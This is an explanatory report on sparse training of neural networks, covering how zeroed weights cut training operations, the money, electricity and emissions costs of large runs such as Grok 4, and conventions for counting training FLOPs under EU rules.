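# Sparse training and the compute and energy costs of large neural networks

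## How a neural network is trained and what it means for it to be sparse

Sparse training trains a neural network while skipping much of the arithmetic. Either many of the network's weights, the numbers it adjusts during training, are held at zero so that multiplications by them can be skipped, or whole parts of the network go unused for any given input. Researchers have removed connections from small networks since the 1980s, mostly to make the finished model smaller. As models grew, interest moved to training itself. In *Ten Lessons We Have Learned in the New "Sparseland"*, a short handbook for researchers, Liu and Wang (2023) attribute this shift to the rising financial cost and environmental impact of training.

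### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion of them. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists. The numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations. They depend on the input, whereas the weights change only during training.

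The main work of a layer is a matrix multiplication. The layer's weights form a grid, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with one row of the grid supplying the weights for one output. A simple non-linear function follows. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, write a three-layer network in this way (without the constant offsets that most layers also add):

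f(x) = σ(W₃ · σ(W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)))

Here x is the input, W₁ to W₃ are the weight matrices and σ is the ReLU.

Most large language models are transformers, which use two types of matrix multiplication. *FIGFLEX* (2026), a paper on chip design, distinguishes linear layers, which multiply activations by weights, from attention, which combines information from different tokens by multiplying activations by other activations. Setting weights to zero therefore does not reduce the computation needed to multiply activations by each other in attention.

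Language models are usually trained to predict the next token. In the forward pass, the text goes through all the layers and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures the error as a single number, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An update rule then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These operations make up one training step, which is repeated over many batches of text.

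The backward pass also consists largely of matrix multiplications. Each weight matrix requires one multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind. One of the backward multiplications computes the gradients of the weights, and the other carries the error to the previous layer.

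### Why GPUs do this work

Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) counted the operations for three sizes of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training*. Matrix multiplication accounted for more than 99 per cent of the operations in each. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, used about 325 matrix multiplication operations for each operation of any other kind.

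Matrix multiplication suits the hardware. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data only by four, so a chip spends more of its time computing and less waiting for numbers to arrive from memory. How To Scale Your Model gives this as a large part of the reason designers build networks around matrix multiplication.

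Graphics processing units (GPUs) are good at multiplying matrices. Each number in the output can be computed independently of the others, so a GPU can work on many at once by running thousands of copies of the same small program on different pieces of data. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has 16,896 general-purpose cores that can each perform one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. It also has Tensor Cores, which are circuits that only multiply small matrices. With them, the chip can reach about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*.

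A step's share of the operations can differ from its share of the running time, however. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) timed the training of one layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the operations but only 61 per cent of the running time. The remaining 39 per cent went to steps such as normalisation, which do little arithmetic but move a lot of data to and from memory. Halving the time spent on multiplication would have cut the layer's running time by about 30 per cent. Chips and software have changed since, so the 61 per cent figure is out of date, but speeding up multiplication alone still doesn't reduce the time spent on the other steps.

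### A matrix with twelve zeros

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOPs are a count of such operations, and FLOP/s is a speed. A small layer with four inputs and four outputs is enough to show how zeros affect the count. Twelve of its sixteen weights are zero:

```
      | 0  2  0  0 |        | 5 |            |  2 |
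W  =  | 0  0  0  0 |    x = | 1 |    W · x = |  0 |
      | 1  0  0 -3 |        | 2 |            | -4 |
      | 0  0  4  0 |        | 3 |            |  8 |
```

The sparsity of this matrix, the fraction of entries that are zero, is 12/16 or 75 per cent. Its density is 25 per cent. A dense computation, which uses every weight, performs 16 multiplications and 12 additions (three for each row), for a total of 28 FLOPs. People usually round this to two FLOPs per weight, which gives 32 here. Course notes from the University of Washington use the same rounding, with 20 FLOPs for multiplying and summing two lists of ten numbers.

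Twelve of the sixteen products must be zero. Skipping them gives the same answer with four multiplications and one addition, which is in the third row. Under the rounded rule, the count falls from 32 FLOPs to 8, in proportion to the density.

A chip can skip the multiplications by zero only if it has a mask, a record of which weights the network keeps and which it holds at zero. Without a mask, it multiplies 5 by 0 just as it multiplies 5 by 2, and it performs all sixteen multiplications. The mask also takes up memory. For a matrix of 100 million eight-bit weights, Hoefler and colleagues calculate that no sparse storage format saves memory below 10 per cent sparsity.

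The backward pass offers similar savings. For a single input, the dense version of this layer needs 16 multiplications forward and 32 backward, for a total of 48. If training ignores the absent weights completely, each of the three products, one forward and two backward, needs only 4 multiplications, and the total falls to 12. Some methods, though, use the gradients of absent weights to decide which ones to bring back. Whenever a step computes those gradients, one of the backward products needs all 16 multiplications again, and the total rises to 24, which is half of the dense total instead of a quarter.

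### Kinds of sparsity

The zeros in the matrix above are weight sparsity, and they stay the same whatever the input. The layer's output shows activation sparsity. After the ReLU, the four outputs become 2, 0, 0 and 8, so the next layer can skip every weight that would multiply the second or third of them. These zeros depend on the input. If the last number in x had been 1 instead of 3, the third output would have been 2. *ActTail* (2026) points out that a chip that skips those weights avoids both multiplying by them and fetching them from memory. That work concerns models already in use, and training seems to tolerate activation sparsity less well. Hoefler and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which zeroing activations in the forward pass did more harm than zeroing weights.

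A mixture-of-experts network skips arithmetic in much larger pieces. It contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them, often two. The multiplication inside a chosen expert is dense. Liu and Wang count this design as a form of sparse training with a changing mask. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *When Data Is Scarce*, because training within each expert remains dense, whereas training with sparse weights spreads the updates over a larger pool of individual weights. Keeping them separate is safer for estimating costs, because GPUs process large dense blocks much more efficiently than scattered single weights, so a speedup measured on experts is not evidence that sparse weights will also run faster.

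The position of the zeros matters for the same reason. Unstructured sparsity allows zeros anywhere. It usually preserves accuracy best at a given sparsity, and Liu and Wang treat its accuracy as a ceiling for other patterns. But GPUs gain little speed from it. At the other extreme, a method can remove whole rows or columns. The second row of the example contains only zeros, and deleting it leaves an ordinary dense matrix with three rows, which any chip can process faster.

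2:4 sparsity lies between these and allows at most two non-zeros in every group of four entries. According to *Amber Pruner* (2025), NVIDIA introduced it with its Ampere generation of chips. Every row of the example satisfies the rule, but the hardware reserves two places per group whether or not both hold a non-zero, so it would perform eight multiplications where four suffice. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) reports slightly worse results from training language models with such patterns, and a remedy, which is to mix sparse steps with dense ones. For a model with 7 billion weights, the best mixture was one sparse step to 3.5 dense steps, so fewer than a quarter of the steps could bring any savings.

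Finally, the mask can stay fixed or change. A fixed mask is chosen before training and kept for the entire run. Dynamic sparse training changes the mask at intervals, switching some weights off and an equal number on, so that the sparsity stays constant. Wu and colleagues, for example, drop the weights closest to zero and pick their replacements at random. They describe such networks by their dense-equivalent size, N/(1−S), where N is the number of non-zero weights and S is the sparsity. A network with 120 million non-zero weights at 87.5 per cent sparsity has a dense-equivalent size of 960 million. Researchers have tried dynamic sparse training on images, time series and reinforcement learning, but according to *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026), it remains underexplored for large language models.

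### Pruning a finished model is something else

Much of the literature on sparsity is about pruning. In standard pruning, engineers train a dense network to the end, score the weights by importance, set the least important to zero, and often train a little more to recover lost accuracy. Hoefler and colleagues call this the most common schedule and note that it aims to improve performance during inference, the use of the finished model. It does not reduce the compute or energy used in training, because pruning starts only after the full dense training run, and any extra training adds to the total. The savings come each time someone uses the model, and may be large for a popular one.

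Some methods prune the network gradually during training. They save operations only in the later steps, and the hardware must have enough memory for the full dense network at the start. Sparse training in the strict sense starts with a sparse network and never trains the dense one.

The survey by Hoefler and colleagues finds that existing methods can make models 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy, with "corresponding theoretical gains" in computation and energy. That range covers methods of all these types, and a model that is 100 times smaller after pruning may have taken at least as much computation and energy to train as its dense original.

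### The argument for sparse training

As a proposal for reducing the cost of training, sparse training depends on five premises. The full saving requires all of them.

1. **Sparsity cuts the operations in a training step.** In the small example, 48 multiplications became 12. The reduction for a real network is smaller wherever attention, the remaining dense layers or the gradients of absent weights still need the full computation.

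2. **The result is as good as that of a dense network trained at the same cost.** Matching a large dense network is not enough if a smaller dense network would have matched it for the same money. The number of steps counts too, and Liu and Wang warn that some sparse methods need more steps to reach full accuracy, which can cancel the saving in each. On the favourable side, Wu and colleagues matched dense accuracy with roughly 8 to 10 times fewer training FLOPs in experiments where text was scarce and the models saw it repeatedly.

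3. **Skipped operations shorten the run on real chips.** The chip has to find the remaining weights and keep its circuits busy with them, and the steps that are not matrix multiplications take as long as before.

4. **A shorter run uses less electricity.** Energy is power multiplied by time. A run that takes half as long uses half the electricity only if the hardware draws the same power as it did before.

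5. **What is saved is not spent again.** A developer who can train the same model for half the price may keep the difference, or may put it into a model twice as expensive.

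## What one large training run costs in money, electricity and emissions

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a language model that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that the run cost $490 million, used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity and about 750 million litres of water, and emitted the equivalent of about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide (CO₂). Epoch based these figures on typical hardware values and on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

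### Amortised cost, rental price and purchase price

A developer that owns its chips can use them again after a run ends, so charging the full purchase price to one model would overstate what that model cost. An amortised cost charges the run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, derive this loss from the pace of technical progress. New chips offer more computation per dollar each year, and on that basis existing ones lose about 28 per cent of their value annually. The formula is:

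amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the 28 per cent loss written as a continuous rate. For example, a chip worth $40,000, including its share of the server and the network, loses about $1.47 of its value in each hour of training, not counting the cost of electricity.

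A simpler method is to multiply the chip-hours by the hourly rate that cloud companies charge, which already includes electricity and networking. Cottier and colleagues found that this method gives costs about twice as high on average. They consider it an overestimate for most large developers, which own their chips or rent them under private agreements.

Buying the whole cluster costs much more than the amortised cost of one training run. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million for hardware and energy, and a purchase price of $800 million for the hardware. The purchase price indicates who can enter the field. The amortised cost is the better measure of what a more efficient method saves, because a shorter run uses up less of the hardware's value even if the developer buys the same number of chips.

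### From chip power to electricity, carbon and water

An H100, the NVIDIA chip that xAI used, draws at most 700 watts. The ordinary processors, memory and network connections in its server also draw power, as do the cluster's switches and management machines. Cooling the building takes more electricity, and transformers lose some as heat. Engineers express this cooling and transformer overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing requires another 0.2 kWh for cooling and losses.

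Epoch AI has broken these layers down for data centres with GB200 systems, a newer NVIDIA product. The whole server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, the other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and the building multiplies it by a further 1.4. The total is 2.44 times the power of the GPUs, which therefore account for 41 per cent of it. The factor of 1.4 is a PUE at peak operation. Averages over a year are lower, and Epoch uses an average PUE of 1.14 in its model of data centre costs. Using the peak value instead of the average would make an energy estimate about 23 per cent too high.

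Emissions depend on carbon intensity, the amount of CO₂ released per kWh, which varies with the source of the electricity. Estimates usually convert other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO₂ with the same warming effect, written CO₂e. Making the chips, servers and buildings also causes emissions. An analyst could spread these over the life of the hardware, as with the purchase price, but Epoch's figure for Grok 4 covers only the electricity. The water figure includes consumption at both the power plants and the data centre.

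### The Grok 4 estimate step by step

Epoch starts from 246 million H100-hours. It obtained this number from what is known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up the next one. The rest is multiplication:

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of one H100, over 246 million hours | 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Other computing hardware | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
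| Cooling and power conversion (PUE) | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average power as a share of the maximum | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch gives the total as 310 GWh. Its figures for water and emissions match the slightly higher 315.

Epoch estimates the cost by multiplying the 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour, which gives $467 million to $541 million, with a median of $490 million. It also calculates the cost from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and again gets $490 million. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement supports the hourly price but doesn't test the number of hours.

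The water estimate is 754 million litres, based on about 0.6 litres per kWh for generating electricity from natural gas and 1.8 litres per kWh for the data centre. The emissions estimate is 154,000 tons, based on a carbon intensity of 0.49 kg per kWh for gas. Epoch assumes that the electricity came from gas because xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time.

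The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts emissions from the Grok 4 run at 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch's estimate. With gas-fired electricity, that would correspond to about 149 GWh. Epoch's result would fall to about 76,000 tons without the factor of 2.03, so either a different choice of which equipment to count or a lower carbon intensity could explain nearly all of the gap. The emissions of this run are therefore uncertain by a factor of about two, before allowing for any error in the chip-hours.

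### Why saving money mostly means saving chip time

Each H100-hour in Epoch's estimate used about 1.28 kWh, including all overheads. Epoch assumes a price of $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh, so the electricity for one hour cost between 10 and 26 cents, while the chip cost about $2 to rent. The 310 GWh for the whole run cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5 to 13 per cent of the $490 million.

Electricity makes up a similar share of data centre costs. Epoch AI has modelled a typical American facility with one gigawatt of computing equipment, running at 71 per cent of capacity and paying 8.34 cents per kWh. It would spend about $590 million a year on electricity, or 7 per cent of its total yearly cost of $8.5 billion. The share depends on how long the equipment lasts. If the owner replaces it after three years, the yearly total rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls below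 5 per cent. If the equipment lasts seven years, the share would be about 8 per cent.

At Epoch's prices, a sparse method that halved the electricity used by the Grok 4 run but occupied the chips for just as long would save between $12 million and $31 million. A method that halved the chip-hours would save about $245 million. The financial case for sparse training therefore depends much more on shortening the run than on reducing the chips' power draw.

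The electricity bill doesn't reflect the difficulty of getting enough power. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes developers who could not get grid connections quickly enough and turned to generating power on site, usually from natural gas. For such developers, a method that lowered power draw could be worth more than the electricity it saved, because training could start sooner or use more chips.

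### How fast the cost has grown

The study by Cottier and colleagues remains the main source on how training costs have changed over time. It covers frontier models, which they define as those among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. The first version, which the team summarised in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), included 45 models. The revised version has 41, the latest from the end of 2023. For each model, the researchers collected or estimated the chip type and number of chip-hours, looked up the hardware's price at the time, calculated the amortised cost and added the cost of electricity. Google does not sell its AI chips, called TPUs, so the researchers estimated their price from manufacturing costs and comparable GPUs.

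In both versions, the estimated cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9 in the revised version. Estimates based on rental prices gave a factor of 2.5, and leaving out the models trained on TPUs raised the factor to about 3. The growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model, because the methods give similar rates even though their estimates for individual models differ by a factor of two.

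On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network between servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development, including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent of that cost, staff for 29 to 49 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. The staff figure is the least certain. The team had to infer working time from the lists of contributors in published papers, and much of the pay is in company shares. If those shares are excluded, staff account for a third or less of the cost. The study also leaves out data centre buildings and the acquisition of training data.

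Shorter runs do not directly reduce spending on staff. Sparse training might even increase it if engineers have to write special software to make the training fast.

If costs continued to grow 2.4 times a year, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Public estimates for 2026 are well below that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database up to July 2026. That record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have multiplied it by about 18 over the same period.

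In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, even though it estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth may have slowed, or data on larger runs may be missing. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models.

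Company accounts show the rough scale of current spending, but their totals can't be divided reliably among individual models. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both sums include the cost of running models for customers. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

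### The final run and the research behind it

The $490 million for Grok 4 covers only the final run, which produced the released model. Before that run, a developer tries out ideas on smaller models, generates training data, and trains some models that it never releases. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run alone.

Newer evidence suggests that research takes a larger share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. For the Chinese companies, they estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed that training usually achieves, and rental prices, then compared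 it with total R&D compute spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate for 2024.

| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total spending was thus 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, above the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed. Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. A company's total includes basic research that belongs to no particular model. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they take a larger share of the money than of the operations. Denain and Wu cover only three companies, with wide margins of error, but in all three the final runs took less than a quarter of the money.

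If OpenAI had used a sparse method only for its final training runs in 2024 and halved their cost, its research compute bill would have fallen by about 5 per cent. To save more, the method would also have to work in experiments. That is possible in principle, since many experiments are training runs, but a method that needs a lot of tuning could require extra experiments.

### Who can still afford to train, and who can check the results

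Cottier and colleagues warn that costs on this scale restrict frontier training to a handful of large companies and government institutions. They suggest that so few developers could find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but they also see drawbacks in a narrower range of perspectives, especially from academia, and a lack of public oversight of a powerful technology.

Companies already produce most notable AI models. Of the 95 on Epoch AI's list for 2025, companies produced 87, academic institutions produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five, according to Stanford HAI. The figures do not show how much of this is due to the cost of training, since companies also have more data and can pay researchers more. Compute spending also varies widely among companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch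 AI.

Cost also affects who can verify a developer's claims, because the most direct check on a training method is to repeat the training. Few outsiders could pay to repeat a run like Grok 4's. Even if training were cheaper, they would often lack the training code, which developers kept private for 80 of the 95 models.

Some evidence suggests that capable models can be trained on smaller budgets. DeepSeek put the final run of its V3 model at $5.576 million in rented chip time, though Mytton notes in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that this is not the full cost. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and comparable results on several benchmarks. But the report's chart for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, shows a large gap, with Olmo 3 scoring 78.1 per cent and Grok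 4 scoring 92.7 per cent.

Even a tenfold cut in cost would leave the Grok 4 run at $49 million. More companies could afford that, but it would still be far beyond an ordinary university laboratory's budget. Academic researchers would benefit more from savings on the smaller models they already train.

### An early estimate that was 88 times too high

Concern about the environmental effects of training goes back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which also raised concern about the financial cost. The paper estimated the electricity use, emissions and financial cost of training several language models of the time, including BERT and GPT-2, from the hardware, its power consumption and the length of the training. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the paper argues that relying on huge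 amounts of compute for leading results harms the environment and creates inequity between researchers.

Strubell and her colleagues' highest estimate was about 280 tons of CO₂e, for the neural architecture search Google used to develop the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the standard language model design. A neural architecture search is an automated procedure that tries many network designs to find a better one.

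Two years later, a team made up mostly of Google staff recalculated the figure using internal company data (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*). They arrived at 3.2 tons for 1,360 days of computation on a single TPU, which meant the earlier estimate was about 88 times too high.

Most of the error arose because Strubell and her colleagues assumed that the search trained full-size models, when Google had used much smaller ones as stand-ins. This made their energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment. The remaining factor of about 4.7 reflects how far Google's chips, buildings and electricity supply differed from the average.

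Patterson and colleagues also objected to counting the search in the emissions from training a model, because a developer searches for a design once per type of problem and can then reuse it many times. Using the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a Google chatbot, cut training emissions by 48.5 tons, about 15 times what the search had emitted. The same reasoning applies to research on sparse training, where the emissions from developing a method could be small compared with the savings if many developers adopted it.

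The dispute shows where outside estimates can go wrong. These estimates multiply several factors, so an error in any one of them changes the result in proportion. The largest error here was in the amount of computation, which only the developer knew, while an outsider can look up watts and PUE. The corresponding input in the Grok 4 estimate is the 246 million chip-hours. If the true number were half as large, the estimates of cost, electricity, water and emissions would all halve. The true number could also be larger than Epoch assumed.

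Google's staff could correct the 2019 estimate because they had the company's records and chose to publish figures from them. Google had an interest in a low figure, but it published the inputs, so other researchers could reuse them. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper on another architecture search, scaled the 3.2 tons to its own search and got 2.06 tons. The new search used 16 per cent less chip time, and its electricity had a 22 per cent lower carbon intensity (0.336 kg per kWh, compared with 0.431). Developers disclose much less about the largest models today, so a similar mistake about one of them might never be discovered.

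Carbon intensity and hardware can affect emissions more than the design of the network does. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues calculated that a developer following best practice in 2019 could match the original 2017 Transformer with 65 times lower emissions. The Evolved Transformer, a better network design, made training about 1.3 times faster. The other factor of about 50 came from better chips, more efficient data centres and cleaner electricity. They called the effect of a data centre's location on carbon intensity "a big surprise". A developer who only wanted to reduce emissions might therefore gain more from moving a run than from making it sparse, though it could also do both.

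### One run beside a national economy

Even the largest known training run is small compared with a whole country's energy use. The 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 is about as much energy, in all forms, as 4,000 Americans use in a year, or roughly one part in 90,000 of the national total. On Epoch's higher estimate, the run emitted about as much as four airliners do in a year. Ostrovsky concludes that AI's effect on the climate is still modest. Training is only one use of data centres, which together consume 5 per cent of American electricity, according to Our World in Data.

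Those who are more worried about emissions point to how fast they are growing. Stanford HAI writes of a "concerning environmental toll", and its estimates of emissions from individual training runs rise from 588 tons for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5,184 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 72,816 for Grok 4 in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, is an exception at 597 tons. Leading chips now perform about ten times as much computation per watt as they did a decade ago, but developers have scaled up their models faster than that. Training Gemini Ultra in 2023 took an estimated 35 megawatts, while training Grok 3 in 2025 took more than 100.

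Ostrovsky judges the present effect modest but reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. A 100-day run at that level would use 24,000 GWh, 77 times as much as training Grok 4. That would still be less than 0.1 per cent of the energy the United States uses today, so the number of such runs and the research that goes with them are a stronger concern than the size of any single run.

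A single training run can already have large local effects. Ten gigawatts is more than the largest American power plant can generate. xAI trained Grok 4 in Memphis, where it installed gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. In an analysis for *TIME* that Ostrovsky cites, University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

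## How the operations of a training run are counted

The case for sparse training begins with the premise that it needs fewer operations than dense training. Researchers usually express the saving as a ratio, such as 0.23 times the FLOPs of dense training, and they nearly always calculate it on paper. Training a network with 90 per cent of its weights at zero can take anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent of the operations of dense training, depending on which gradients the method computes. The EU and California also use the number of operations in a training run to decide which developers have extra legal duties.

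### Counts, speeds and multiply-accumulates

FLOPs are a count of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is a speed, and even professionals confuse the two. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's note on the EU's AI Act, defines training compute as a number of "floating point operations per second", but the Act's best-known threshold, 10²⁵ FLOPs, is a count. One H100 chip at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second would take about 320 years to perform that many operations, and 10,000 chips would take about 12 days. A speed of 10²⁵ FLOP/s would require about 10 billion H100s.

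A second confusion, over whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it are one operation or two, changes the count by a factor of two. Matrix multiplication consists of such pairs, and chips usually perform each pair as one instruction, called a multiply-accumulate. Some papers count the pair as one operation. *ELRT* (Sui, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study of compact image networks, does this in its formula for the number of operations in a layer, although it calls the result FLOPs. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2020) counts multiplications and additions separately. It puts one forward pass of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, at 8.2 billion FLOPs, which would be 4.1 billion multiply-accumulates.

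Whether a multiply-accumulate is counted as one operation or two affects absolute totals, but not the ratio between sparse and dense training if both use the same convention. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is 0.8 × 10²⁵ multiply-accumulates, so counting each one as a single operation would wrongly put the run below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) note in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition, though the term usually covers all elementary arithmetic operations. They see FLOPs as attractive mainly because anyone can calculate them without knowing the hardware, which makes results from different laboratories comparable.

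### Six operations per weight and token

For a dense language model, a short formula gives the count. At two FLOPs per weight, the forward pass of a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOPs per token. The backward pass has twice as many matrix multiplications, so it needs about 4N. Training on D tokens takes

C ≈ 6 · N · D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets parts of the AI Act, include several worked examples. In one, training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens took 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. In another, training a model with 600 million weights on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs. The smaller model needed more computation because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

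Image networks use each weight many times per image, so 6ND does not apply to them directly. The backward pass still takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times the operations of a forward pass per image. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 32,000 steps of 4,096 images each, or about 131 million images in total. At 8.2 billion FLOPs per forward pass, training takes 3 × 8.2 billion × 131 million ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the total they report.

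The formula leaves out several kinds of work:

- *Attention.* This work uses no weights, so its cost doesn't appear in N. Suppose that a model represents each token as a list of d numbers (its width) and reads texts of n tokens. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights and needs 24d² FLOPs per token in the forward pass. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, on average n/2 of them, at about 4d FLOPs each, which adds 2nd. The extra share is therefore n/(12d). At a width of 8,192, attention adds 8 per cent for texts of 8,192 tokens and 133 per cent for texts of 131,072 tokens.
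- *Recomputation.* To save memory, developers often discard activations after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds another forward pass, and the chips then perform about 8ND operations.
- *The update rule.* Changing the weights takes perhaps a dozen operations per weight, but only once per step. If a step covers a million tokens, the matrix multiplications take six million operations per weight, and the update is negligible.
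- *Number precision.* An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although many chips perform the 8-bit operation faster and with less energy.

The Commission's guidelines also mention the limit that attention sets, but they compare one twelfth of the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width used in the derivation above, probably by mistake. A model with a billion parameters would pass the Commission's test even if it processed texts of a billion tokens, although attention would then take far more operations than everything else.

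### What a step of sparse training costs

Later papers have adopted Evci and colleagues' method of counting operations for sparse networks. In this method, f_D is the number of operations in a forward pass through the dense network, and f_S is the number for the sparse network. A dense training step takes 3f_D operations. The number for a sparse step depends on what information about the absent weights the training method requires.

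If a method does no computation for absent weights, all three matrix multiplications shrink and the step takes 3f_S operations. This applies when the mask never changes or when the method picks new weights at random.

Methods that choose new weights by their gradients keep the forward pass and the passing back of the error sparse, at 2f_S, but pay the full f_D for the weight gradients. Sparse Networks from Scratch, a method from 2019, keeps a running average of the gradient of every weight and so pays 2f_S + f_D at every step. RigL, the method that Evci and colleagues introduced, needs the dense gradients only when it changes the mask. If it does so once after every ΔT ordinary steps, the average cost of a step is

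(3f_S · ΔT + 2f_S + f_D) / (ΔT + 1)

The arrangement that takes the most operations is a sparse forward pass with a fully dense backward pass, which totals f_S + 2f_D. Sui and colleagues calculate this total for GrowEfficient, which learns a score for each channel (a group of weights that it keeps or removes together). Updating the scores requires passing the error through the removed channels as well.

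The following table applies the formulas to a network with 90 per cent sparsity, assuming f_D = 1, f_S = 0.1 and ΔT = 100. A dense step takes 3 units of computation.

| Use of absent weights | Cost of a step | In the example | Share of dense training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3f_S | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradients once after every 100 steps | (3f_S · ΔT + 2f_S + f_D) / (ΔT + 1) | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Gradients at every step | 2f_S + f_D | 1.20 | 0.40 |
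| Dense backward pass | f_S + 2f_D | 2.10 | 0.70 |

Raising the sparsity further greatly reduces the operation count only for the methods in the first two rows. Even if f_S fell to zero, a method that needs all weight gradients at every step would still use a third of the operations of dense training, and one with a dense backward pass would use two thirds.

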